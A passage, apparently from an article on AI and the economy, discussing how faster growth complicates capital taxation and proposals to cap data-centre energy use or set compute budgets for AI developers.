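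Faster growth would also make it harder to tax capital. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and he puts all his new investment in the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that he would have twice as much in the low-tax country after about a decade with a 5 percent return, and within a year with a 100 percent return. They hope that AI will make agreements easier by improving monitoring and making threats of punishment more credible, but they call this hope tenuous.

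Governments might find it easier to limit the resources competitors use than how rich they become. *The economic alignment problem* suggests restricting data centres' energy use or setting "compute budgets" for AI. A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity, and a cap would restrain AI systems whether or not their goals had a limit. But the cap would have to cover every serious competitor, and governments would have to lower it as better methods let developers do more with the same computing power. Physical limits will slow growth in the very long run even without an agreed cap, but competitors that reached those limits might still want more.
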